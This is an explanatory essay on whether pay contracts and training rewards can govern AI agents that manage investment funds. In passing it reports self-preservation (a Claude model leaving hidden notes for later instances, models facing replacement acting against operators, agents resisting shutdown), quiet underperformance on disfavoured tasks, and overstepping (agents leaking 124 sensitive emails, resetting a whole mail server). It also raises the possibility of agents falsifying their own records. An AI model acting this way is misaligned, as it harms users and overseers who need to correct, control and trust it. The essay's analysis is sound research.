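An investor who sees only the results of a single fund cannot rely on its pay terms to tell a skilled manager from a mimic, even when the manager is a human with savings and a career to lose. Inspection makes those terms more useful. If the contract forbids selling options and an independent administrator checks the trades, an unskilled manager has to take risks that are more likely to show up as ordinary losses. A high-water mark can then cost her future fees, and deferring her bonus gives investors time to cancel it.

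## Which of these terms could bind an AI agent

Suppose the investors in the example fund replace the manager with an AI agent and offer it the same contract: 20 percent of profits above a high-water mark, half of it deferred, with a clawback if the fund closes at a loss. Whether these terms change what the AI agent does depends on four premises about it:

1. It wants what the contract gives or takes away.
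2. It owns something that the investors can take.
3. It still exists, as the same party, when the bill comes.
4. It has a record that follows it, and it cares about that record.

A human manager usually meets all four to some degree, but critics argue that current AI agents meet none. Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that these systems have "no assets, no reputation, no freedom at stake". Kolt makes the fullest case, starting with AI agents' goals.

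### Wanting the money

Kolt divides incentives into carrots, such as a share of profits, and sticks, such as fines. Both rely on the recipient's self-interest. He quotes Lemley and Casey's point in *Remedies for Robots* (2019) that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and maximize whatever their programmers tell them to. Crediting $50 to an account in a travel-booking AI agent's name will not make the agent search harder for a cheap flight unless its design or training makes the $50 matter.

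Penalties have the same weakness. A fine or a prison sentence deters only a party that values money or freedom, and by default AI agents do not explicitly value either. Investors can still end the relationship, which stops further losses whatever the AI agent values. Kolt notes that even this can be disruptive if important work depends on the AI agent, and some AI agents may be able to resist a shutdown.

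Developers could, however, program an agent to take money into account. Lemley and Casey accept that a penalty can deter a robot if its algorithm includes the cost. For example, a trading program could rank trades by expected profit minus expected fines. It would reject a trade that earns $100,000 but carries a 10 percent chance of a $2 million fine, because that trade scores minus $100,000. Courts regularly fine companies, which, like the program, have no feelings about fines.

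A real fine costs the company's owners money, and they can change how the company behaves. But the trading program's decisions depend only on the developer's number. The program would reject the trade even if no court ever collected the fine, and would accept it if the developer had left the fine out. A contract with the investors would not affect these decisions unless someone connected its terms to that number.

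Lemley and Casey wrote before the language models behind today's AI agents existed, and "programmed" describes those models poorly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that developers train such systems towards a goal but cannot be sure what the systems end up optimizing. Reading a model's code therefore cannot show whether it wants money, although researchers have run experiments that offer models payment. Kolt himself reports limited but growing evidence that AI systems pursue something like self-interest, but a system that tried to avoid a shutdown would not necessarily want a performance fee.

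### Owning something to lose

The first obstacle to binding an AI agent is legal, and it arises before any question about the agent's money. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American law on acting for others, requires both the principal and the agent to be a "person". Kolt notes that this includes individuals, organizations, governments and any other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and take on obligations.

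*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, says that AI agents currently cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit licenses. The investors' contract would therefore be with the firm or person behind the AI agent. Even a performance fee, which a manager can accept without having any savings, must go to someone who can legally receive it.

Lawmakers could change this, as they did for companies. Hadfield and Koh describe a system in which an AI agent could sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would need to control assets that a court could seize, and several proposals discussed later address this requirement.

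The right to own property does not help if the party owns very little. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and treats the liability as a $30,000 penalty. In his model, a party can take care at a cost of x, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident causes a loss of L, the best level of care for everyone together minimizes

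x + p(x)L

A risk-neutral party that must pay for any accident it causes, but has only y in assets, chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)y rather than x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. When y is smaller than L, it takes too little care.

Suppose care costs the party the equivalent of $5,000 in effort and cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 20 percent to 10 percent. Under strict liability, the party pays for every accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so taking care removes the whole expected penalty.

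| Party's assets | Expected penalty that care avoids, strict liability | Expected penalty that care avoids, negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $30,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| None | None | None |

The party takes care when the amount in the table is more than $5,000. With $30,000 in assets, it takes care only under the negligence rule, and with no assets it never takes care.

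Shavell was writing about people and firms, so one could object that human managers are judgment-proof too. The manager who promised her investors $126 million could pay only $2 million of the $36 million she owed.

The objection is right that ownership is a matter of degree. But the manager still has a reason to avoid losing her first $2 million, and Cheong and colleagues point out that people also risk their future income, relationships and freedom. An AI agent is at the bottom of the table, where neither liability rule has any effect. The usual contract also compensates for a manager's limited wealth by putting her future pay at risk, but this works only if the party wants future pay and will be around to receive it.

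The law sometimes requires people to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance before doing something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can reduce risk but may also shut out parties with few assets. An AI agent could meet such a rule only if someone else supplied the money.

### Being the same party when the bill comes

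Deferred pay assumes that the party who took the risk is the party who later loses the bonus. This is easy to check for a manager. It is much less clear for software that a firm can copy, delete and update. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, are one AI agent or seventeen. (An instance is a separately running copy.)

Suppose a deployer divides the fund among seventeen instances, and in year 1 one of them takes a hidden risk that causes a large loss in year 3. The investors want to cancel its deferred bonus. There are several candidates for the party that should lose it:

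- The session in which the instance made the trade ended long ago.
- The instance may no longer exist, or the deployer may have duplicated it, leaving several copies with an equal claim to the bonus.
- The model version is shared by the sixteen instances that did nothing wrong, and by the provider's other customers. The provider may also have withdrawn it by year 3.
- The next version has different weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and took no part in the trade.

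*How to Count AIs* suggests counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This is difficult in practice because nobody can read a model's beliefs from its weights, so observers have to infer them from its behavior. Instances also vary in how long they last, from one short task to an entire long project.

A longer delay makes this problem worse. In the earlier example of funds that might collapse, the cheapest time to pay the manager's bonus was after five and a half years. OpenAI's first AI agent, Operator, dates from January 2025, so none of the company's AI agents has existed for half that long. A reward at the end of a single task would avoid most of this problem, but it would arrive before any slow-moving damage came to light.

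Human identity is arguably also partly a legal invention. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the Qin state in ancient China, which imposed surnames on its people to make them easier to tax. Companies also keep the same legal identity after all their original staff have left. A register could give each AI agent an identity that survives copying and updates, although no such system exists yet.

A register would establish which party owes the money, but it would not give the instance making today's trade a reason to care. The manager is careful in year 1 because she herself will be poorer in year 3, whereas an instance would need to care about its successors. Hadfield and Koh mention one possible sign of such concern. During Anthropic's safety tests, a Claude model that anticipated losing its memory tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. This might reflect concern for later instances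 or only an attempt to continue a task, and it doesn't show whether the model would give up a profitable trade to protect a later instance's bonus.

### A record that follows it

Reputation looks more promising, because a model version does have a public record. Researchers publish test results, journalists report failures, and customers can compare the model with its rivals before they buy. In some ways, this record is better than a manager's, because a customer can test an AI agent on 1,000 trial bookings, more trials than any employer could give a job applicant. If the agent gets 970 right, the customer can estimate its true success rate to within about one percentage point, provided that the trials resemble real bookings and the errors are independent.

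Repetition helps less in investing. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same AI agent may make the same mistakes at the same time. If 100 independent funds had returns as variable as the example fund's, their average return over one year would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If 100 copies of one agent ran the funds and the correlation between their returns was 0.9, the standard error would be about 22 points, nearly the same as for a single fund.

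It is also unclear how well a model's record predicts what a particular AI agent will do. Cheong and colleagues explain that the firm that trains the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who adds instructions and tools, and the user all shape what an agent does. A model that books flights well for one travel company may do badly with another company's tools. They also cite an evaluation of 14 leading AI agents, which found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not made the agents reliable from one run to the next.

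Copying also makes a good record easier to fake. Foster and Young's mimic had to pretend that her 20 funds had separate managers in order to spread her risk over them. A deployer could give 16 copies a small account each and have each copy make one independent even-odds bet a year. After four years, one copy on average would have won every bet, and the deployer could advertise that copy's record. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents might be able to erase or falsify their own records.

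Even an accurate record deters only a party that cares about it. If customers leave after a model fails publicly, the provider loses the income, not the model. Kolt cites the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train AI agents to take those reputations into account. The public record would then influence the agent through the provider's choices. Similarly, a regulator's ban could stop a model version from managing money, but there is little reason to expect the threat of a ban to make the model more careful beforehand.

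### What each term requires

The table applies the four premises to the terms in a manager's contract.

| Term | What it takes hold of | What the party needs | Could it bind an AI agent today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance fee | Pay for profits in the current period | A wish for pay | No, unless a developer ties the fee to the AI agent's goal |
| High-water mark | Fees on later gains | A wish for future pay; continued existence | No, for the same reason, and the AI agent may not last until the fund recovers |
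| Malus | Pay awarded but not yet handed over | A wish for future pay; continued existence | No, although the payer can still withhold money from a firm |
| Clawback | Pay already received | A wish to keep money; assets; continued existence | No, because it has nothing to return |
| Co-investment | Savings held in the fund | A wish to keep money; assets; continued existence until the loss | No, because it has no savings |
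| Reputation | Future clients and jobs | A wish for future work; continued existence; a record | Only indirectly, because lost business hurts the provider |

Of the six terms, only clawbacks and co-investment require existing wealth, so an AI agent's lack of assets directly rules out only those two. Performance fees, high-water marks and malus depend on the manager wanting future pay, so they can bind a young manager with no savings. They could also bind an AI agent that started with nothing, if it wanted future pay, lasted long enough to receive it and had some legal way to hold it.

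Every term in the table depends on an AI agent wanting something, so giving it a bank account would achieve nothing if it did not care about the balance.

### An AI agent that nobody pays

An AI agent that earns no performance fee also lacks the temptation the fee creates. With the fund at $90 million, it gains nothing from the fair bet that tempted the manager, and it has no reason to close the fund to escape the high-water mark or to copy the market to protect its career. Hadfield and Koh add that most people dislike work, whereas developers might be able to design AI agents that do not shirk. If they succeed, much of a manager's contract would address problems that an AI agent doesn't have.

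But an instruction can create the same temptation as a fee. Suppose the investor tells the AI agent to get the fund back above $120 million by December. If the agent leaves the fund at $90 million, it is certain to fail. The fair bet gives it a 50 percent chance of success, and the bad bet, which loses $9 million on average, gives it a 40 percent chance. An agent that follows the instruction literally would prefer either bet to doing nothing. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that if an objective leaves out something people care about, an AI system will often push that thing to an extreme. Here, the instruction leaves out how much the fund may lose.

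A lack of self-interest does not make an AI agent loyal to its user. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists as a common misconception the idea that AI agents are more loyal than people. It points out that their trainers, hosts and providers also impose rules on them. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, although none of the models earned a commission.

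In another reported case, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner said a request was urgent. A human assistant who did this might be suspected of taking a bribe, but the AI agents had no such motive, so better pay would not have prevented the disclosure.

### When the problem is competence

Kolt also argues that incentives would often fail to prevent AI agents' mistakes even if the agents wanted money. Incentives address problems of motivation, such as a chief executive who puts her own interests ahead of the shareholders', but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. For example, a customer-service AI agent may misstate a company's policy because the question is unlike anything in its training data, and offering it a bonus would not supply the right answer.

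Cheong and colleagues cite an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another started background processes that would never stop by themselves. When someone asked about such processes in general, it correctly identified the risk but did nothing about the ones it had started.

Kolt acknowledges that honest incompetence is a problem with people too. Pay terms such as the high-water mark can discourage weak managers from applying, but only if the applicant can turn down a contract and has some idea of her own skill.

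AI agents are poor candidates for this kind of screening. They do not usually choose their employers, and Cheong and colleagues report that language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. The models are also bad at predicting their own costs. On the same coding task, one run can use up to 30 times as many tokens (the units of text customers typically pay for) as another run of the same model. If an agent had to choose between a fixed price and a share of the savings, the customer would learn little from its choice. Testing the agent beforehand and limiting what it can do are more useful, for much the same reason that investors need to inspect a mimic's trades.

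### Repaying the client

A contract term can deter a party from causing a loss, compensate the client afterwards, or do both. Kolt quotes the economist Eric Rasmusen, who suggested that economists want to give people incentives to do the right thing, while lawyers want to "mop up" the damage after someone does the wrong thing. A clawback that a manager pays out of her own money does both, but with an AI agent, compensating the client is separate from deterring the agent.

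Suppose the deployer received the $4.0 million performance fee for year 1 and the fund closes at $90 million a year later. A clawback returns $4.0 million to the investors whether the money comes from the deployer, the provider or an insurer. The investors still bear the fund's $10 million loss, as they would with a human manager. The AI agent's lack of assets doesn't affect this repayment as long as someone else has agreed to make it and can afford to.

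Other terms can protect investors in the same way. A high-water mark reduces the fees investors pay even if the AI agent that picks the investments is indifferent to fees. First-loss capital from the deployer absorbs losses before investors' own money does.

Whoever has to pay for a loss also has an incentive to prevent it. A deployer that expects to return its fee might test the AI agent more thoroughly or restrict its trades, though the effect depends on the contracts and liability rules that apply to firms. Insurance can weaken this incentive. Shavell found that insured parties may take less care if the insurer cannot observe their precautions and adjust the premium. An insurer that can check how the deployer tests its AI agent is better able to preserve the incentive.

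Damage to a provider's reputation does not compensate investors. If the provider loses half its customers after its AI agent ruins a fund, the fund's investors recover nothing from those lost sales.

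## Whether AI models respond to pay, and how training differs from it

A performance fee works only if the recipient wants money, and researchers have tested whether language models do by offering them some. In December 2023, after a social media post claimed that models answered better when users promised a tip, the experiments in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) added offers of $1 to $1,000 to questions for ChatGPT and Llama 2. Later experiments cover more models and measure the models' enthusiasm separately from the quality of their work.

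### Offering models money

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. The models got 68.1 percent of answers right when told there was no pay and 68.6 percent when promised $0.50 per correct answer. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either.

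Each of these figures is based on 3,680 answers, so chance could move the gap between them by about two percentage points either way. That leaves room for a small benefit from the offer but not a large one. (The accuracies are better evidence than the paper's significance tests, which include some impossible p-values above 1.)

The reasoning models in Belotti and colleagues' sample can take more or fewer intermediate steps before answering. The paper's argument that a model has no effort to hold back, because each question triggers a fixed computation, is therefore too simple for them. The researchers also marked any response longer than 2,048 tokens as wrong, so a model that reacted to the bonus by reasoning for longer could have lost marks.

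"Motivation" can mean what a model says about itself, which task it picks or how well it works. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, measured all three in five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, using 1,305 small tasks. In one version, they told the model it would earn $1,000 for completing the task successfully.

The models then rated their own motivation higher. When they had to pick one of two tasks, they picked the one with the $1,000 reward 81.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 50.0 percent when neither task carried a reward. But the quality of their work, as scored by GPT-4o, improved only in some cases. In four of the five models, threatening to take money away had a larger effect than promising it. Models reliably did worse work when told that their effort would make no difference.

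The experiment stopped the models once they had named a task, so they never had to do the work they chose. Models learn from human writing, in which people usually prefer paid to unpaid work, and the models may have continued that pattern. They could also have taken the reward as a hint about which task the user wanted done. Either explanation would account for the 81 percent even if the models did not want the $1,000.

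Models also tended to do better on tasks for which they reported more motivation, with average correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. This may only mean that they give low ratings to tasks they cannot do. For example, one task was to count from one to a billion, which was impossible because the experiment cut answers off after 1,000 tokens.

### What an unpaid promise can test

Nobody in these experiments paid a model. The results show that a sentence about money rarely improves a model's answers, which is useful for anyone planning to write a bonus into an AI agent's instructions. They don't show how a model would respond to money it could hold and spend, or to a promise from someone who had kept earlier ones. A model might also have wanted the money but been unable to answer any better.

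Money may be the wrong thing to offer AI models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking based on some of a model's choices predicted 94 percent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

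Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The experiment included 8,400 pairs.

The models could do better work when asked. Entries written after a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of their comparisons with entries written without one. Entries from models told they were "world-class" won 61.2 percent of the time against entries from models told they were "skilled." These comparisons show that the tasks left room for improvement and that the judges could detect it, which makes the null result more informative than the one in *Artificial Effort*. But the sponsor was still fictional, and a model may treat a fictional stake differently from a real one.

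*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared promises with resources in 240 runs, using one model from DeepSeek and another from the Kimi series. The 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents, had checkable answers. In half the runs, the prompt included a statement that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on its success. With the smaller model and a fixed thinking budget, the success rate was 90.0 percent without this statement and 86.7 percent with it, a difference of two tasks out of 60, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.62).

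In the other runs, Su sent the more valuable tasks to the larger model, gave it more time to think and allowed a second attempt after a failure. Success on scheduling, the hardest group of tasks, rose from 0.60 to 1.00. This shows the value of resources but is not evidence about motive. An investor who hired a more skilled manager and gave her a research team might get a similar improvement without changing anyone's pay. The improvement also comes from only 15 tasks, because the smaller model already solved every task in the other three groups.

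### Stakes that do affect behavior

Some stated consequences change a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse competition entries when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, these entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries for a competition that named no cause, and only 29.9 percent when the entries were grant abstracts. The researchers deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may be a milder form of refusal. The result suggests that an AI agent can do poor work without openly declining the job.

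Payoffs also matter when they determine which action is best. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a game about hidden effort. A model can answer its own question for 0.35 points, or give up those points and pay a fee to discover a hazard that threatens its partner. Helping the partner earns the team 1 point, of which the model gets a share. If the fee is 0.10, the model gains by helping only when its share is above 0.45.

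Each model made 3,015 decisions with different fees and shares. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as precise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to that point, although it helped in 46 percent of the decisions where it lost points by helping. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 percent of those decisions. Both Claude models understood the payoffs perfectly, and their explanations sometimes prioritized protecting the partner.

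The points had no value outside the game, so the result is closer to following instructions than to wanting pay. It still helps explain why the $0.50 bonus had no effect. Changing the points in Malenfant's game changes the best move, but a bonus does not change the right answer to a sum. The investor's instruction to get the fund back above $120 million is more like the points, because it can make a gamble the best way to follow it.

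Models do less well with stated payoffs when they have to judge their own chance of being wrong. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, asked 11 leading models of the time to maximize a score that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − λ(1 − p)

by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 100 points, it needs to be more than 99 percent sure. Yet the models typically declined to answer less than 1 percent of the time, and they got more than 10 percent of the answers wrong. At that error rate, a penalty of 100 gives an average score of about −9 points a question, while a model that answered nothing would have scored zero.

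*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) also cites simulated tests in which leading models facing replacement acted against their operators' wishes.

### How reward differs from pay

Developers can use training to change a model's behavior without persuading it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called a reward, but the model does not keep or spend it. A fund manager works for a bonus because she already wants money and expects to receive it later. Training changes the model before customers use it, whether or not the model wanted anything beforehand.

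Mohamadi and colleagues found that penalties had much more effect in training than in prompts. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult math problems and varied the penalty λ in the reward. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, but the model declined to answer 34 percent of the problems, and right answers fell from about 89 to 63 percent. A penalty of 1 was a better compromise, with 6.25 percent wrong and 87.6 percent right.

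This was a different model from the 11 that had ignored the stated penalties, so the comparison is not exact. However, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with a range of penalties, stating in each prompt which one applied. It became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained separately for each penalty.

Pay can also serve as the reward a program learns from. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a contract that pays for a language model's work in proportion to the quality of the output. In the study, simple learning programs acted for both sides of the contract. One set the share to pay, and the other chose which model to use and how much computing effort to spend. Each tried different options and came to favor those that brought the best returns. Both ended up close to the choices that contract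 theory predicts. So a payment rule can steer a program that learns from the payments, even if it had no earlier preference for money.

### Gaps in the reward

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have compared reward functions to what economists call incomplete contracts, which don't specify what to do in every situation. A fund manager's contract is incomplete too. If it doesn't mention a new kind of investment, she can ask the investors what they want, or rely on the professional norms that Arrow thought so important. If she and the investors have a dispute, a court can decide what the contract implied.

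A reward function only assigns scores, and those scores can encourage behavior the developer may not have wanted. For example, developers commonly give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with even a small chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so training encourages the model to guess.

A reward based only on a fund's profit would leave larger gaps, because it would not include limits on borrowing or on how much of the fund the AI agent may put into one company. If heavy borrowing raised profits in the training data, the agent would learn to borrow heavily. The developer can add a penalty for borrowing, but she can penalize only the problems she has thought of.

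Other things a model learns may fill some of the gaps, much as professional norms do for a manager. Claude Fable 5 protected its partner even when the game's payoffs favored leaving the partner at risk. An investor can't count on this, because GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff in the same situation.

### Rewards with and without a floor

Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to manage the example fund, which stands at $90 million. The agent gets 1 point for every $1 million the fund ends the year above a target of $120 million, and zero if the fund ends below the target. Under a symmetric reward, the agent also loses 1 point for every $1 million below the target. The table shows the average reward for leaving the fund alone and for the two bets from the earlier sections.

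| What the AI agent does | Average reward with a floor of zero | Average symmetric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fund at $90 million | 0 | −30 |
| Makes the fair bet (an equal chance of $135 million or $45 million) | 7.5 | −30 |
| Makes the bad bet (a 40 percent chance of $135 million, otherwise $45 million) | 6.0 | −39 |

With the floor, training favors either bet over leaving the fund alone, just as the performance fee did for the manager. With the symmetric reward, training doesn't favor the fair bet over doing nothing, and it discourages the bad one.

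Limited liability seriously constrains a manager's pay, because a symmetric fee requires the manager to have savings. It does not restrict the rewards a developer can use to train an AI agent, which can be symmetric even though the agent owns nothing. If the bet fails, the agent's score is −75, and the software can use that number to adjust the weights.

The developer could go further and count each dollar lost from the current $90 million as two. The fair bet would then score 45 points if it succeeded and −90 if it failed, an average of −22.5, so training would discourage it. But it would also discourage the good investment from the discussion of co-investment, which takes the fund to either $120 million or $66 million. That investment gains $3 million on average, but its average score would be −9. Mohamadi and colleagues saw an extreme case of this problem with logic puzzles, where a model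 trained with a penalty of 20 points stopped answering altogether.

A floor does not always lead to gambling. *Shortermism and excessive risk taking in optimal execution with a target performance* (2025) models a broker who sells a client's shares and earns a fixed fee for reaching a performance target, and nothing otherwise. The broker sells too quickly but does not take excessive risks. The broker's fee is the same however far the result exceeds the target, whereas the reward in the table keeps growing. The AI agent in the table also has no safe way to reach its target, because the fund would have to gain a third of its value within a year.

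Even a symmetric reward can only penalize losses that happen during training. An AI agent that learns from 20 years of market history might discover the mimic's strategy of selling insurance against a rare event. If the event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is an 82 percent chance that it never happens in those 20 years. The strategy would then look profitable in every year of the training data, and training on the same history repeatedly would not reveal the risk. The agent would learn to behave like a mimic without intending to deceive the investors.

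### Losses that appear after training

A developer can include delayed losses in the reward if the training simulation runs for long enough. If a trade in the first simulated year causes a loss in the third, scoring the model at the end of year 3 lowers the reward for making that trade. This is the closest equivalent in training to deferring a manager's bonus. It depends on the simulation showing how the damage would develop, which is hard to get right for losses nobody has seen before.

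A real loss often arrives too late for training to affect the decision that caused it. If an AI agent makes a bad trade with investors' money in year 1 and the loss appears in year 3, the developer can use the case to train the next version, which may help future investors by avoiding similar trades. But the version that made the trade had already finished its training, and retraining it in year 3 would produce a model with different weights.

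Retraining could work like a clawback only if the AI agent expected it and cared about it when making the trade. The agent might then try to hide a loss instead of avoiding it, as a manager who fears a clawback might.

### How trading models take risks

Recent studies give some idea of how much risk trading models take, but do not test the effect of a reward floor. *TrustTrade* (2026) reports that larger language models favored strategies with high potential rewards and more risk of loss than those chosen by smaller models and people. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that placebo feedback about risk could make such models sound more aware of it, and that false audits could make them needlessly cautious. An AI agent's descriptions of its trades are therefore not a reliable guide to how cautious it is.

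A trading system's settings may matter more than the model's reasoning. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two groups of AI agents that managed capital over six months. A slider fixed how much they borrowed, even though market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. One slider setting accounted for 62 percent of liquidations, in which a position is forcibly closed after heavy losses. The leading models did not differ measurably in the quality of their decisions. The paper recommends automatically adjusting borrowing to volatility, which the system's operator could do without retraining the model or offering it a bonus.

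## Contracts with the firms and people behind an AI agent

The operator of a trading system is usually a firm, with money and a reputation to lose. Investors may therefore not need an AI agent that wants to be paid. They could sign the usual contract with the firm and leave the firm to control the AI agent. On this view, the AI agent is only a tool, so the contract can work even though the agent is indifferent to money.

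A large firm can accept terms that no individual manager could. Yoo and Giannetti, in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* (2024), model a user who pays a developer to align an AI system with the user's ethical aims but cannot observe the developer's effort. If the developer is risk-neutral, the best contract lets it keep the whole benefit and pay the user a fixed price. The manager in the example owned too little to honor such a contract, but a provider worth billions of dollars could. However, Yoo and Giannetti do not consider whether the developer can afford its losses, and even a provider that can would still have to agree to bear them.

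### Who is paid when a model picks the trades

AI-driven funds held only about 1.2 to 1.4 percent of US hedge fund assets from 2022 to 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). Funds open to the general public also use AI. The AI Powered Equity ETF launched in 2017, using a model running on IBM's Watson to select stocks. It charged investors a flat 0.75 percent of assets a year, and the fee went to the firms behind the fund, as it would have if people had picked the stocks.

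The management firm also keeps its legal duties when it uses a model. In the United States, an investment advisor owes its clients care and loyalty. In January 2025 the hedge fund firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle SEC charges over its trading models. According to the SEC, employees had identified weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma also repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

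Sometimes individuals face the consequences. In 2011 the SEC barred Barr Rosenberg, a co-founder of the investment firm AXA Rosenberg, from the industry for life after he concealed an error in the firm's model.

In both cases, people knew about a fault and failed to deal with it. If a careful firm discloses the risks and then loses money on a permitted trade, investors have a much weaker claim, whether a person or a model made the trade.

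### How AI providers charge for their work

A management firm that buys its AI agent from a provider is also a principal, and it faces a hidden-action problem with that provider. Providers mostly charge by the token or by subscription. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that charging by the token rewards long answers, while a subscription rewards the provider for cutting the cost of each answer. Under per-token pricing, a customer pays three times as much if the provider's system writes 6,000 tokens where 2,000 would do.

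The provider may also run a cheaper model than the customer expects. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cai and others which concluded that customers struggle to detect this substitution from the responses alone. More reliable checks would require the provider to release statistical data or use special hardware to prove which model it ran.

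Paying a provider by outcome gives it less reason to substitute a weaker model, because the weaker model would earn it less. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe 2026 guidance in which Amazon suggests paying the supplier of a recruitment AI agent one amount for each candidate the agent successfully screens and another for each hire. The customer no longer has to count tokens or identify the model, but does have to choose the outcome carefully, because a supplier paid for each hire has little reason to care whether the new employee stays.

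An investor who pays a performance fee is already paying by outcome. Paying that fee to an AI provider instead of a fund manager does not fix its other weaknesses, such as the reward for gambling and the difficulty of telling skill from luck.

### Paying for a better check

Saig and colleagues study a contract in which the customer sees a cheap signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a more accurate one. Suppose a hospital pays a provider to summarize medical records. The provider can secretly use either a strong model, which costs it $1 per summary, or a weak one, which costs almost nothing.

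A free automatic check passes 50 percent of the strong model's summaries and 25 percent of the weak model's. The hospital can also have a doctor review a summary for $0.50. The doctor approves 80 percent of the strong model's summaries and 20 percent of the weak model's, regardless of the first check's result.

If the hospital relies on the free check and pays b for each summary that passes, the provider uses the strong model only if

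0.50b − 1 ≥ 0.25b

The payment must therefore be at least $4. Half of the summaries pass, so the hospital pays $2 on average for work that costs the provider $1.

If the hospital instead requires both a pass and the doctor's approval, the chance of payment is 40 percent with the strong model and 5 percent with the weak one, so a payment of $2.86 is enough.

| Contract | Average payment to the provider | Average cost of reviews | Total cost per summary |
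|---|---|---|---|
| Free check only | $2.00 | None | $2.00 |
| Doctor reviews every summary | $1.14 | $0.50 | $1.64 |
| Doctor reviews only summaries that pass the free check | $1.14 | $0.25 | $1.39 |

The last contract costs the least because the doctor reviews only summaries that could earn a payment. The calculation resembles the one for deferred pay, except that the hospital gets better evidence by paying a doctor instead of waiting, as the investor did.

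Saig and colleagues assume that the provider never pays the customer. If the provider could pay the hospital $1 in advance for each summary, the free-check contract would cost the hospital only $1.00 on average, which is what the strong model costs to run. Customers therefore benefit when a provider has money to put at risk and agrees to such terms.

Inspection can also cost too much to be worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, the better model costs 1, its work is worth 2, and only an inspection costing 1 can show which model the provider used. Paying for the inspection uses up the customer's entire gain.

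To reduce this cost, the hospital could send the doctor a random 1 percent of the summaries that pass and pay the provider $286 for each one she approves. The average payment would stay at $1.14, and the reviews would cost a quarter of a cent per summary. However, the provider would earn nothing on 99.6 percent of its work. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical in their extreme form and study limits that would rule them out, such as requiring that an inspection never increase the payment.

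A test of this approach used published data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for long answers without checking them and $0.47 for short answers that won the comparison. The customer gained $1.00 per task on average, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective inspection. These figures assume a winning answer is worth $2, and no provider worked under the contract.

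The customer's freedom to leave causes another problem. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) considers users who cannot tell bad luck from deliberate cuts in quality and may cancel at any time. Under some performance contracts, a user who always cancels after the first failure owes the provider nothing at that point. A provider that expects this has no reason to pay for the better model. Investors who can withdraw at any time may similarly weaken a long-term contract.

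### Do AI agents share their providers' interest in profit?

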